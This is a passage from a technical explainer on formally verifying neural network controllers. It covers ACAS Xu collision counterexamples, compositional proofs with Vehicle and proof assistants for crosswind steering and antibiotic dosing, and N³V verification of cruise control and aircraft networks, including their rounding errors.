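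The first genuine counterexamples usually appeared in under a minute. In one of them, the intruder starts about 61,500 feet behind the ownship and a little to its left. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. If the ownship kept going straight, the intruder would pass more than 4,000 feet to its right. The system advises COC for seven seconds, then orders a weak right turn and keeps ordering right turns until the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees and flown into the intruder's path. After about a minute the aircraft are 254 feet apart, which counts as a collision, and the system's turn orders caused it.

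It is hard to say how much this should count against the system. A slow aircraft with a very fast one behind it is an unusual encounter, and the designers never promised that collisions were impossible. They measured how much the system lowers the risk over many simulated encounters, and a system can do well by that measure while causing a few collisions. But the speeds are within the range for which the designers trained the networks. Bak and Tran don't report whether the original lookup table would have given the same advice, so it is unclear whether the fault came from the table or from the compression.

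Simulation can find only some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters under the same ideal conditions in batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and the gap shrank during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches would contain none. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, every collision occurred with the ownship flying at 452 feet per second or slower, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

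Most of the counterexamples involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. They succeeded for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

The proof applies to the system with rounding, so a collision could still occur in the original. One way to close this gap would be to install the rounding in the aircraft, although this would make the advice slightly worse. The system would then behave like a large lookup table again, which Bak and Tran consider an advantage for certification. The proof also covers the aircraft's positions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone between two checks, so a complete proof would have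 to enlarge the zone. Bak and Tran mention that known methods can do this.

The range of safe speeds doesn't extend much lower. With the original networks, the search between 950 and 1,000 feet per second found a collision at an ownship speed of 964. The aircraft started 75 seconds before losing vertical separation, and the system kept advising right turns until then.

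## Steering in a crosswind and dosing a drug: requirements derived from a system proof

The ten ACAS Xu properties cannot guarantee that aircraft stay apart because nobody derived them from that goal. Engineers can instead start with the goal for the whole system, try to prove it, and find out what the proof requires of the network. That requirement is still an open-loop property that a verifier can check, but proving it now guarantees something about the car or the patient.

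In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) derive requirements for two controllers from system proofs. One controller steers a car in a crosswind, and the other doses an antibiotic.

### Two proofs that fit together

Daggitt and colleagues write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. Φ is the goal for the whole system, such as "the car never leaves the road". They look for a property of the network, ψ, that makes both of these statements true:

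ψ(N)

for every function f: ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

A verifier proves that the network N has the property. A person then proves that any function f with the property keeps the system safe, using a proof assistant (or interactive theorem prover), a program that checks every step of a proof written in it. Substituting N for f gives the goal, Φ(W(S(N))).

The proof about f doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it is the same for 20 neurons as for 20,000, and an engineer who retrains the network only has to run the verifier again. The split also uses each tool for what it does well. Daggitt and colleagues reported in 2025 that the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers could handle up to millions. But those verifiers prove open-loop properties, and the goal covers the whole drive.

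Other tools follow the network and the plant together, step by step, and compute every state the system could reach. They need less human work, but their guarantees usually cover only a fixed time, rarely more than a few hundred steps. To get past this limit, Teuber and colleagues had already developed VerSAILLE, which splits the proof into two halves. They joined the halves on paper, while Daggitt and colleagues join them inside the proof assistant.

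### Keeping the car on the road

Boyer, Green and Moore (1990) proved in *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* that a small hand-written program keeps a vehicle on course in a changing crosswind. Daggitt and colleagues use the same problem but replace the program with a neural network and add an imperfect sensor.

The road is 6 metres wide, so its edges are 3 metres from the centre line. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line (negative on one side), v the sideways velocity it has built up by steering, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading. All four start at zero. Each step then goes as follows:

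1. The wind changes by some amount d, which is at most 1 in either direction: w′ = w + d.
2. The car moves: p′ = p + v + w′.
3. The sensor measures the new position with an error e′ of at most 0.25: s′ = p′ + e′.
4. The controller reads s′ and the previous reading s, and changes the velocity: v′ = v + c(s′, s).

The controller does not receive wind measurements, and the wind can become arbitrarily strong as long as it changes slowly. The goal is to keep the car within 3 metres of the centre line forever.

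To find out what this requires of c, we look one step further ahead. The next position is

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + v + c(s′, s) + w′ + d″.

By step 2, v + w′ equals p′ − p, the distance the car has just moved. So

p″ = 2p′ − p + c(s′, s) + d″.

The wind speed and the velocity have both dropped out. The controller doesn't need to know either of them, because two successive positions reveal their combined effect. It has only readings, though, so we replace p′ with s′ − e′ and p with s − e:

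p″ = [c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s] − 2e′ + e + d″.

The sensor errors can add at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres and the wind at most 1 metre. The edge is at 3 metres, which leaves 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 metres for the expression in brackets. The postcondition therefore requires the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading to be less than 1.25 in absolute value.

The precondition comes from the same numbers. A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre line, so its sensor reads at most 3.25. The network has to meet the requirement whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

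The derivation also gives the sensor accuracy required for this argument to hold. If errors could reach 0.5 metres, the network's share would shrink from 1.25 to 0.5. At two thirds of a metre, the share would be zero and no controller could meet the requirement.

### Why the proof has no time limit

At first the argument looks circular. The property promises something only if the readings are in the region, and the property is also what keeps them there. Induction resolves this. It requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step. This one works:

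- the latest reading is at most 3.25 in size and at most 0.25 from the true position;
- p + v + w is less than 2 in size.

The sum p + v + w is where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't change. At the start everything is zero, so the invariant holds.

Suppose the invariant holds now. The wind changes by at most 1, so the next position is less than 3 metres from the centre line and the car is still on the road. The next reading is less than 3.25 in size. Both readings are in the region, so the network's property applies. The new value of p + v + w is the expression in brackets plus sensor errors, which is less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. The invariant holds again, and the same step works for every reading.

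The 1990 problem has the same structure. A proof published by Imandra, which makes one of the proof assistants, uses whole-number positions and speeds, an exact sensor, and a list of 13 "good" combinations of position and speed. In all 13, p + v + w lies between −2 and 2.

Unlike the aircraft in ACAS Xu, the car can't leave its region as long as the wind and the sensor behave as assumed, so the verifier covers every input the network receives.

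Daggitt and colleagues first carried out this proof in 2022 with a three-layer network of over 20,000 nodes. Marabou proved the network's property in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Earlier proofs of this kind inside proof assistants had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes. But Daggitt and colleagues admit that the task is easy and the network is far larger than necessary. The formula c = s − 2s′ makes the expression in brackets exactly zero, and two ReLUs are enough to compute c.

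### Writing the requirement in Vehicle

The two halves of the proof must use the same ψ, so the engineer writes it once, in Vehicle. For the car, the specification looks roughly like this:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
now    = 0
before = 1

@network
steer : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

rescale : Readings -> Readings
rescale x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

inRegion : Readings -> Bool
inRegion x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

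meetsLimit : Readings -> Bool
meetsLimit x =
  let push = steer (rescale x) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < push + 2 * (x ! now) - (x ! before) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . inRegion x => meetsLimit x
```

The exclamation mark picks an entry from a list, so "x ! now" is the current reading. The file gives only the network's type, and the engineer supplies the trained network separately. Vehicle then produces three things from the specification.

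Before verification, the property is negated and its values in metres are rescaled. The expression it limits can be too high or too low, so Marabou gets a query for each case. Few people who know about cars would recognise these queries as a rule for staying on the road. In one, Marabou searches for rescaled readings x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and an output y with y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25.

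For training, Vehicle turns the property into a formula that measures how badly a network violates it. The training software can then reduce the formula's value along with the usual error on the data. This makes a successful proof more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

Vehicle gives the proof assistant a file that declares the network as an unknown function and states the property as a fact about it. In Agda, the first proof assistant Vehicle supported, the file also contains a call back to Vehicle, which looks up whether the verifier proved the property. Agda may recheck a file several times a minute, too often to run Marabou each time, so Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, and checks it against the file on disk. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches, and the proof about the whole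 car fails until the verifier proves the property for the new version.

Vehicle doesn't extend what a verifier can prove. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so a specification that multiplies two inputs produces an error. A specification that mixes "for every" with "there is" also produces an error. Some specifications are over 300 lines long, and a good part of the work on Vehicle went into error messages that point to the line at fault.

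By 2026 Vehicle could export to four proof assistants, Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues had proved the car theorem in all of them. Each export took fewer than 1,000 lines of code inside Vehicle, compared with about 60,000 for the connections to training software and verifiers. The choice of proof assistant matters because the assistants' mathematical libraries differ greatly. Agda's standard library, for example, has no agreed version of the real numbers. The car proof can do without them because it needs only fractions, but a proof about a drug that decays exponentially in the blood requires calculus.

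### Dosing an antibiotic

The second controller gives a patient repeated doses of vancomycin. It reads the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then returns the next dose. The goal is to keep the concentration always at or below a safe limit, C_safe.

The model of the patient is a standard one in which the body is a single container of volume V. The drug enters the blood at a rate set by ka and leaves it at a rate set by ke. A time t after a dose D, that dose contributes the concentration

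C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

This is zero at t = 0, rises while absorption is faster than elimination, and then falls towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t_peak = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke).

The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses so far. The controller gives doses at fixed intervals, and the proof requires each interval to be at least t_peak.

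The precondition sets a range for each input:

| Input | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| concentration | 0 | C_safe |
| temperature (°C) | 36.5 | 40 |
| white blood cell count | 7.5 | 20 |
| age (years) | 18 | 89 |
| weight (kg) | 50 | 100 |

The postcondition is that the dose isn't negative and that

current concentration + C(dose, t_peak) ≤ C_safe.

In words, if the new dose's peak came on top of everything now in the blood, the total would still be within the limit.

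The proof that this keeps the patient safe is by induction on the number of doses. Suppose the doses given so far keep the concentration within the limit at all times, and add one more. The new dose doesn't affect the concentration before it is given, so the limit holds until then. Afterward, the earlier doses have all passed their peaks, so together they contribute no more than they did when the controller gave the new dose. The new dose contributes at most its peak. The total is therefore at most the concentration when the new dose was given plus the new dose's peak. The postcondition keeps this sum within the limit, so the patient is safe at all times, including between runs of the network.

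Daggitt and colleagues set ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30, and these values show why the spacing between doses matters. The concentration from a single dose peaks after 0.25 time units at about 0.0415 times the size of the dose. With no drug in the blood, the largest dose the requirement allows is about 722, which brings the concentration almost exactly to the limit. If the controller runs again immediately, almost none of the first dose has reached the blood, so the reading is still close to zero and another dose of 722 meets the requirement. Together the two doses bring the concentration to almost 60, twice the limit. The current concentration is a safe basis for choosing the next dose only if the concentration from earlier doses has stopped rising.

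Their interval of 2 time units is eight times as long as the proof requires. By then less than 1% of a dose's peak remains, so the doses hardly accumulate.

The peak involves exponentials of irrational numbers, which a verifier can't handle exactly. The specification therefore uses decimal bounds, such as 0.4149 and 0.415 for one exponential, and a Rocq library for numerical estimates proves that the true value lies between them. Rocq is also used for the rule about spacing, because the peak time may be irrational too.

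The network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one output. Daggitt and colleagues trained it through Vehicle, using the specification, and Marabou verified that the property holds. The Rocq proof of the system takes about 1,200 lines and uses some 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a neural controller keeps a continuously changing system safe without a time limit.

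### A mismatch at the limit

The distinction between "less than" and "at most" is difficult to handle in Marabou, so Daggitt and colleagues had to check a slightly different postcondition from the one above. In the version they exported to Rocq, the total must be less than 30 when the current concentration is at most 99% of the limit. Between 99% and 100%, the dose must be less than 0.001. The dose must be greater than zero throughout the region.

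These conditions don't quite imply the original requirement. At a concentration of exactly 30, any dose above zero takes the predicted peak over 30. The excess is at most about 0.00004, which no patient would notice, and lowering the limit slightly in the specification would remove it. But the theorem in Rocq assumes the original requirement for every concentration up to and including the limit, and the exported facts don't imply that. Daggitt and colleagues correctly state that the original properties are sufficient for the theorem, but the exported file contains different ones. A single specification language should prevent small differences like this, but one arose here because the verifier couldn't accept the specification as written.

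### Safe controllers that are no use

A network that always returns a dose of zero satisfies the original drug specification. The concentration never rises, so it never exceeds the limit, but the patient gets no treatment. The adapted version rules out a dose of exactly zero, but it still allows a constant dose of 0.0005, which is less than a millionth of the largest safe dose for a patient with no drug in the blood.

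A controller that does nothing can't meet the car's requirement. If the current reading is 1, the previous one is 0 and the controller returns 0, the expression in brackets is 2, which exceeds 1.25. In this case the car is drifting and the controller fails to correct it. The car and drug requirements differ in this way because their goals differ. Wind pushes a passive car off the road, so keeping it safe requires action. In the patient model, only the controller can cause an overdose, and the goal omits the infection that makes inaction dangerous in reality.

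A car controller can be safe and still drive badly. For example, the controller c = s − 2s′ + 1 keeps the expression in brackets at 1, which is within the limit, so the car never leaves the road. But in a steady wind with a perfect sensor, it drives one metre to the side of the centre line forever. Boyer, Green and Moore had ruled this out for their program with a second theorem, that the vehicle returns to its course once the wind has been steady for four steps, but the neural version has no such theorem.

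With a noisy sensor the car can't return exactly to the centre line, but the derivation above suggests a replacement requirement. In a steady wind, the car's next position is the expression in brackets plus at most 0.75 metres of sensor error. Tightening the limit on that expression from 1.25 to 0.25 in a steady wind would keep the car within 1 metre of the centre in those conditions and within 2 metres otherwise. The verifier would check the same kind of query as before.

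For the drug, a natural addition would be a minimum concentration that the treatment must maintain. No network could maintain a useful minimum in this example, because doses are 2 time units apart and safe doses always leave less than 0.3 in the blood before the next one, compared with a limit of 30. Adding the requirement would have shown that something else in the example needs changing.

Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2025 paper, calling the car a toy scenario and pointing out that a real controller would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles. They see the wider challenge as designing systems in which the safety-critical part is provable without preventing the network from meeting other objectives. On that view, the training data makes the controller useful, and the specification only has to prevent disasters. This division is reasonable, but the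 drug example doesn't test it. They assume a network trained to give the best dose, but they verified a simple network built to show that the specification can be satisfied, and they don't report how well it treats patients.

### The simple patient

The system proof is only as reliable as the model W that it uses. Daggitt and colleagues call the one-container model simplistic and point to more detailed ones, in which the drug also moves between the blood and other tissue. Switching to one of these would require a new derivation, because the time and height of the peak would change.

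Even within this model, the parameter values have to be right for the patient. The Rocq proof holds for any distinct positive ka and ke, but the verifier's result holds only for one choice of values. Suppose a patient eliminates the drug more slowly than assumed, with ke = 2.5 instead of 3.5. The same dose of 722 then produces a peak concentration of about 34.6, well over the limit of 30, although both proofs remain correct. A hospital would have to verify the network again for each patient's values or derive a requirement that covers a range of them. The network takes age and weight as inputs, but they have no effect on ka, ke or V in the model.

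The drug proof also assumes an exact measurement of the concentration, whereas the car proof allows for sensor error. The drug proof could allow for it in the same way. If the measurement could be 2 below the true value, the requirement would have to keep the predicted peak at or below 28 instead of 30.

Finally, the total in the theorem counts only the doses the controller has given. It leaves out drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the first dose. The omission seems easy to repair, since that drug also only declines once it has passed its peak.

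### What the proof assistant takes on trust

Proof assistants such as Rocq are trusted because a small core program checks every step. In both case studies, however, Rocq accepts the statement that the network satisfies ψ as an axiom, without checking it. The only justification for this axiom is Marabou's answer and Vehicle's translation of the query.

Both the verifier and Vehicle could introduce errors. Verifiers are large programs with bugs and rounding errors, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) note in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* that others have exploited such errors to obtain false proofs. In the 2022 version of Vehicle, a user could edit the property in the generated Agda file and Vehicle could not detect the change. The exports to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra still lack the stored hash, so a proof there would still be accepted after a change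 to the network that should have invalidated it.

Daggitt and colleagues accept that their approach enlarges the set of programs one has to trust, but argue that a difference in meaning between Vehicle and the proof assistant is unlikely because Vehicle's language is deliberately small. They have proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the verifier preserve the meaning of the specification. For the export to proof assistants, they give a shorter argument on paper, which assumes that the type checker works correctly.

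Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to prove a verifier as complex as Marabou correct. Instead, for each answer, they have it produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. The evidence for a "no counterexample" answer is a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two cases, and each end point carries a list of numbers showing that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other.

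The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives a small example of such a list. Suppose we want to know whether its output y can reach 1.5 for some x between −1 and 1. Let a and b be the two ReLU outputs. When x is positive, the equations are y = a + b and a = x, with b = 0. Adding the first two equations gives y = x + b. The left side must be at least 1.5 and the right side is at most 1, so this case has no solution. The list is "1, 1", the number of times to add each equation. A verifier may need a long search to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only a few additions and one comparison. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints of this kind have no solution.

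Desmartin and colleagues wrote their checker in Imandra, using exact arithmetic instead of rounded numbers, and proved its mathematical core correct. They have proved only part of what a guarantee for all of it would need, and the checker is slower than an earlier, unproved version in C++. Another obstacle is the size of the proofs to be checked, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes as extremely large. Its method shrinks them by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%.

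Daggitt and colleagues argue against putting everything inside the proof assistant, although this would avoid the division between tools. PyTorch, the common training software, has about 3,500 operations, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in proof assistants supported only three and had trouble with size. Daggitt and colleagues also knew of no proof assistant that could connect to mainstream training software, and anything built inside one proof assistant could not be used in the others.

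*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened part of that argument. It defines, trains and runs networks inside the proof assistant Lean, and computes bounds on the same representation that it runs. Lean checks any certificate from an outside verifier before accepting the result. The fast code for graphics processors remains outside the proofs, and George and colleagues mark it as such. However, the engineer has to build or import the network in Lean, and Daggitt and colleagues doubt that many machine learning practitioners would agree to work in a proof assistant.

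They plan to keep the tools separate and replace trust in the verifier with certificates, an aim that *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) shares. The exported Isabelle/HOL file already states the network's property as an assumption rather than a global axiom. If Isabelle could import and check Marabou's evidence, it could discharge that assumption for the actual network, and every theorem that depends on it would hold without requiring trust in Marabou.

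## Adaptive cruise control: curved regions and rounding errors

The crosswind requirement only adds and subtracts sensor readings, so Marabou can check it. Conditions derived from physics often also contain squares and products. Adaptive cruise control, which accelerates and brakes a car to follow the one in front, is one of the simplest examples, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

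### The braking curve

Let p be the gap between the cars, v the closing speed (how fast the gap is shrinking) and B the strongest braking available. Suppose the car in front keeps a constant speed. Full braking then brings the closing speed to zero in v/B seconds. The average closing speed over that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2B), and the car can avoid a collision if

p ≥ v²/(2B).

With B = 5 m/s², a closing speed of 10 m/s requires a gap of 10 metres, and 20 m/s requires 40 metres. On a graph of gap against speed, the edge of this safe region is a curve, unlike the straight edges of the regions for ACAS Xu, the crosswind and the drug.

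The controller chooses an acceleration a, negative for braking, and keeps it for one control period of T seconds. Afterwards the gap is p − vT − aT²/2 and the closing speed is v + aT. The car must still be able to brake in time from there, so

p − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B).

The first inequality is the precondition and the second is the postcondition. Take v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s. If the car coasts (a = 0), it uses up 1 metre and still needs 10, so it may coast only if the gap is at least 11 metres. At 10.5 metres the car is still in the safe region, but the network must brake. Solving the inequality for a gives the highest acceleration it allows:

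| Gap | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |
| 10.5 m | −2.47 m/s² |
| 11 m | 0 |
| 12.05 m | 5 m/s² |

This postcondition is flawed because it covers only the end of the period. Suppose the gap is 4 millimetres, the closing speed is 0.2 m/s and the car brakes at 4 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the gap is 4 millimetres again and the cars are moving apart at 0.2 m/s, which satisfies the inequality. But halfway through the period the formula for the gap gives −1 millimetre, so the cars have already touched.

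### From a proof about motion to a property of the network

To rule out mistakes like this, someone has to prove that the conditions keep the car safe at every moment of its motion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a logic designed for such proofs. In differential dynamic logic (dL), the formula P → [α]Q corresponds to Hoare's {P} α {Q}, but α can contain choices and differential equations as well as ordinary program steps, and Q must hold after every possible run. For cruise control, the statement to prove is roughly

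start condition → [(choose a; drive for at most T seconds)*] p > 0.

The star means "repeat any number of times", so the statement has no time limit. The driving step can end at any moment up to T, so the statement also covers the time between decisions.

The step "choose a" stands for a control envelope, a rule listing every permitted choice, and not for the network. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits coasting or any other acceleration only under conditions like the one above. To address the flaw, these conditions also require that, if the cars would stop closing before the period ends, the chosen braking is strong enough to achieve this within the gap. Teuber and colleagues proved the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL.

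The VerSAILLE method takes both of the network's conditions from this proof. The precondition is the proof's invariant, which here is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B). The postcondition is a monitor, a formula that is true only if the envelope permits the chosen action in the current state. The program ModelPlex generates the monitor from the envelope, whereas a Vehicle user has to write the requirement by hand.

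A verifier then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the monitor's condition. If no such state exists, the network always acts within the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network. As in the crosswind example, the proof is by induction, so the guarantee holds for any length of time.

Teuber and colleagues verified the network for gaps from 0 to 100 and speeds from −200 to 200, and the theorem covers a drive only while it stays within these ranges. The invariant holds for about 47% of the states in them. In half of the states it excludes, the cars are moving apart, because the invariant squares v and so ignores its sign. They also set B to 100, which in metres and seconds is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the numbers don't describe a real car.

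A bigger limitation is that the car in front never brakes, even though drivers leave a gap in case it does. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and both cars brake at 5 m/s². The closing speed then stays constant, so with a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the cars collide after one second, even though the state was in the safe region. Covering this case would require a new envelope and a new proof, but the rest of the method would work as before.

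### Curved conditions in a verifier built for straight lines

In 2024, the available verifiers accepted only linear conditions. A staircase can replace the curve, but both ways of drawing one cause problems. A simple example is a staircase with a single step at 5, for B = 5 and closing speeds from 0 to 10.

The cautious staircase requires a gap of 10 metres at speeds above 5 and 2.5 metres otherwise. It includes only states in the safe region but leaves out many of them. At a speed of 6, for example, a gap of 5 metres is safe, but a proof over the staircase would not cover it. The generous staircase requires a gap of 2.5 metres at speeds above 5 and no gap otherwise. It covers the whole safe region but also includes unsafe states, such as a gap of 3 metres at a speed of 10, where a crash is unavoidable. The verifier would report counterexamples that the network did not cause.

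The cautious version can be misleading. Teuber and colleagues tried it with NNV, a tool that tracks the network and the car together. With one choice of step sizes, NNV "verified" both a safe network and an earlier network known to cause crashes, for gaps between 2 and 3. The states the staircase leaves out lie close to the curve, where a wrong decision is most likely to be dangerous.

Their own verifier, N³V, uses straight-line bounds to do most of the work and then goes back to the exact curve:

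1. It adds straight-line bounds around each curved condition and keeps the original condition as well.
2. It divides the inputs into tiles, so that each straight-line condition on the inputs is either true on a whole tile or false on all of it. For each tile, it collects all the forbidden outputs into one query.
3. The verifier nnenum checks each tile without the curved conditions. For each counterexample, it returns the whole surrounding piece of the input region in which no ReLU switches between active and inactive. On that piece, the network is a single linear formula.
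4. Z3, a general-purpose solver, checks the piece against the original curved conditions. The linear formula replaces the network, so the only unknowns are the inputs. Cruise control has two, however large the network is.

If Z3 finds a solution, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, N³V discards the piece. Teuber and colleagues proved that this method finds a counterexample whenever one exists, although its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

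The tiles save a lot of work because nnenum never explores the same inputs twice. For cruise control, N³V produced 20 queries, compared with 86 if every forbidden output had its own query. For one aircraft network, the logical structure of the property allowed 39 trillion combinations of conditions, which N³V reduced to about 19,000 queries.

General-purpose solvers were not a practical alternative. Given the whole cruise control problem at once, Mathematica ran out of memory; dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT did not finish within 12 hours; and Z3 and Z3++ returned "unknown".

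### Crashes, near misses and an airship

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of controller:

| Controller | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| cruise control, first version | violated on about 3% of inputs | 87 seconds |
| cruise control, retrained | proved except in one small corner | 124 seconds |
| aircraft, two of eight networks | proved | 17 and 21 minutes |
| aircraft, the other six | violated | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |
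| airship | violated in large parts of the input range | 4.1 hours |

Both cruise control networks have 256 ReLUs. The first makes a fatal mistake at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. With B = 100, the car needs a gap of 3.125 to brake from that speed, so it can still avoid a crash. But coasting for one more period would leave a gap of 2.5, which is too short to brake in.

Teuber and colleagues also used the violations N³V found to train the network further, starting about 13% of the practice drives in the regions where they occurred. After two rounds, the only remaining violations were at gaps below 0.08 and closing speeds below 2. They suggest handing over to an emergency brake there, which is safe because the envelope always permits full braking.

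The aircraft networks belong to a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe in dL. Each network handles one previous advisory, and they proved two networks safe, the ones for "do not climb" and "do not descend". The "do not climb" proof needed step 4 because the straight-line bounds alone produced false counterexamples. In one of the violations, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

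Even the two proofs cover only intruders in level flight and exclude the advisory "clear of conflict". When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both networks.

The airship is the clearest case of a test giving false confidence. Its network had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind, and after 1.4 million training steps it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V nevertheless found unsafe actions in large parts of the input range. The test drew gusts uniformly at random, which almost never produces the dangerous sequences. Whether these sequences are rare enough to ignore depends on how often they occur in real wind, and the test provides no evidence about that.

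Teuber and colleagues also compared N³V with four tools that track the network and the car together over time, using 0.009% of the cruise control states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no result. The tools came from a 2022 competition, so the comparison is dated. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) lists CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax as that year's entrants, and the last two were not in the comparison. Faster tools of this kind would still prove safety only for a limited period.

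### What rounding does to the proof

All of these proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. In practice, most networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Small devices often use fixed-point numbers, integers with an agreed position for the binary point. Either way, every operation can introduce a small error, and these can add up.

A small error matters if the controller has no margin for it. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that drives towards a wall and can't reverse. In each period it may choose any speed that doesn't take it past the wall. With exact numbers this is safe, but once the robot reaches the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and any upward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the problem, because the same error in every period eventually brings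 the robot to the wall. If the robot can reverse, it can choose a slightly negative speed and stay safe despite the error.

The 2024 cruise control envelope has the same weakness. In the braking example, a car with a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s must brake at exactly 5 m/s². If rounding turns this into 4.99, then after one period the gap is 2 millimetres too short. Even with full braking from then on, the car hits the one in front at about 0.14 m/s. The damage is trivial, but under the theorem the cars should never touch.

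Teuber and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players. Demon chooses the control action and tries to keep the system safe. Angel tries to make it unsafe by adding any error up to a limit δ to that action and deciding how the surroundings behave. The envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe. To prove robustness, it is enough to show that every state satisfying the invariant has an action that the envelope would still permit after any error up to δ. A solver for real arithmetic can decide whether this condition holds.

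The cruise control envelope failed, but a revised version was proved both safe and robust. The braking example shows one way to allow for errors. If braking can be off by up to 0.1 m/s², a command to brake at 5 m/s² always produces at least 4.9 m/s², so the region can be calculated with 4.9 instead of 5. The car then needs a gap of about 10.2 metres at 10 m/s.

The network passes if, for every state satisfying the invariant and every error ε between −δ and δ, the envelope permits the network's output plus ε. N³V can check this without a new method because ε is just another bounded variable. Finally, the tool Daisy generates fixed-point code for the network and guarantees that the code's output differs from the exact output by at most δ.

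The costs were modest:

| Network | Verified with exact numbers | Verified with errors | Code generated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| cruise control, three choices | 1.0 minute | 1.0 minute | 2.0 hours |
| aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.8 hours |

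The first network is the retrained one from 2024, and the proof allows an error of up to 1 in its acceleration. The second chooses between full braking, coasting and full acceleration by comparing three scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can change the choice, and greater precision cannot prevent this everywhere. The proof therefore has to show that wherever an error could change the choice, the envelope also permits the new choice.

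A larger δ can also make the code faster. For the robot, a δ of 0.25 let Daisy use at most 17 bits per number instead of 32, which cut the running time from 68 machine cycles to 30. The first cruise control network, however, still needed 31 or 32 bits and ran no faster.

Daisy's code is for specialised chips that use fixed-point numbers, so it doesn't cover a network running in floating point on an ordinary processor. The same safety result would apply to such a network if someone proved a limit on its floating-point error, because the check with ε doesn't depend on where the error comes from. The method also needs an envelope already proved safe in dL. An envelope that fails the robustness check may still be robust, because the state that caused the failure may be one the system can never reach.

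### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also complicates counterexamples. If the network's output on the reported input is extremely close to the limit, one computer may compute a value just above the limit and another a value just below it, so running the network may not settle whether the counterexample is real.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP dealt with this by letting a counterexample miss the conditions by a small fixed amount. The organisers changed the rule in 2026 because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a tolerance on the input enlarges the region, so the tools no longer check the property in the specification. For example, the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has an output of at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.0001 would count as a counterexample, since the output there is 1.0001. One tool could prove the property, another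 could refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

The effect would be even worse for the braking condition. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 9.9999 metres, even full braking breaks the condition. A tolerance on the input would allow this state, so every possible controller would have a counterexample.

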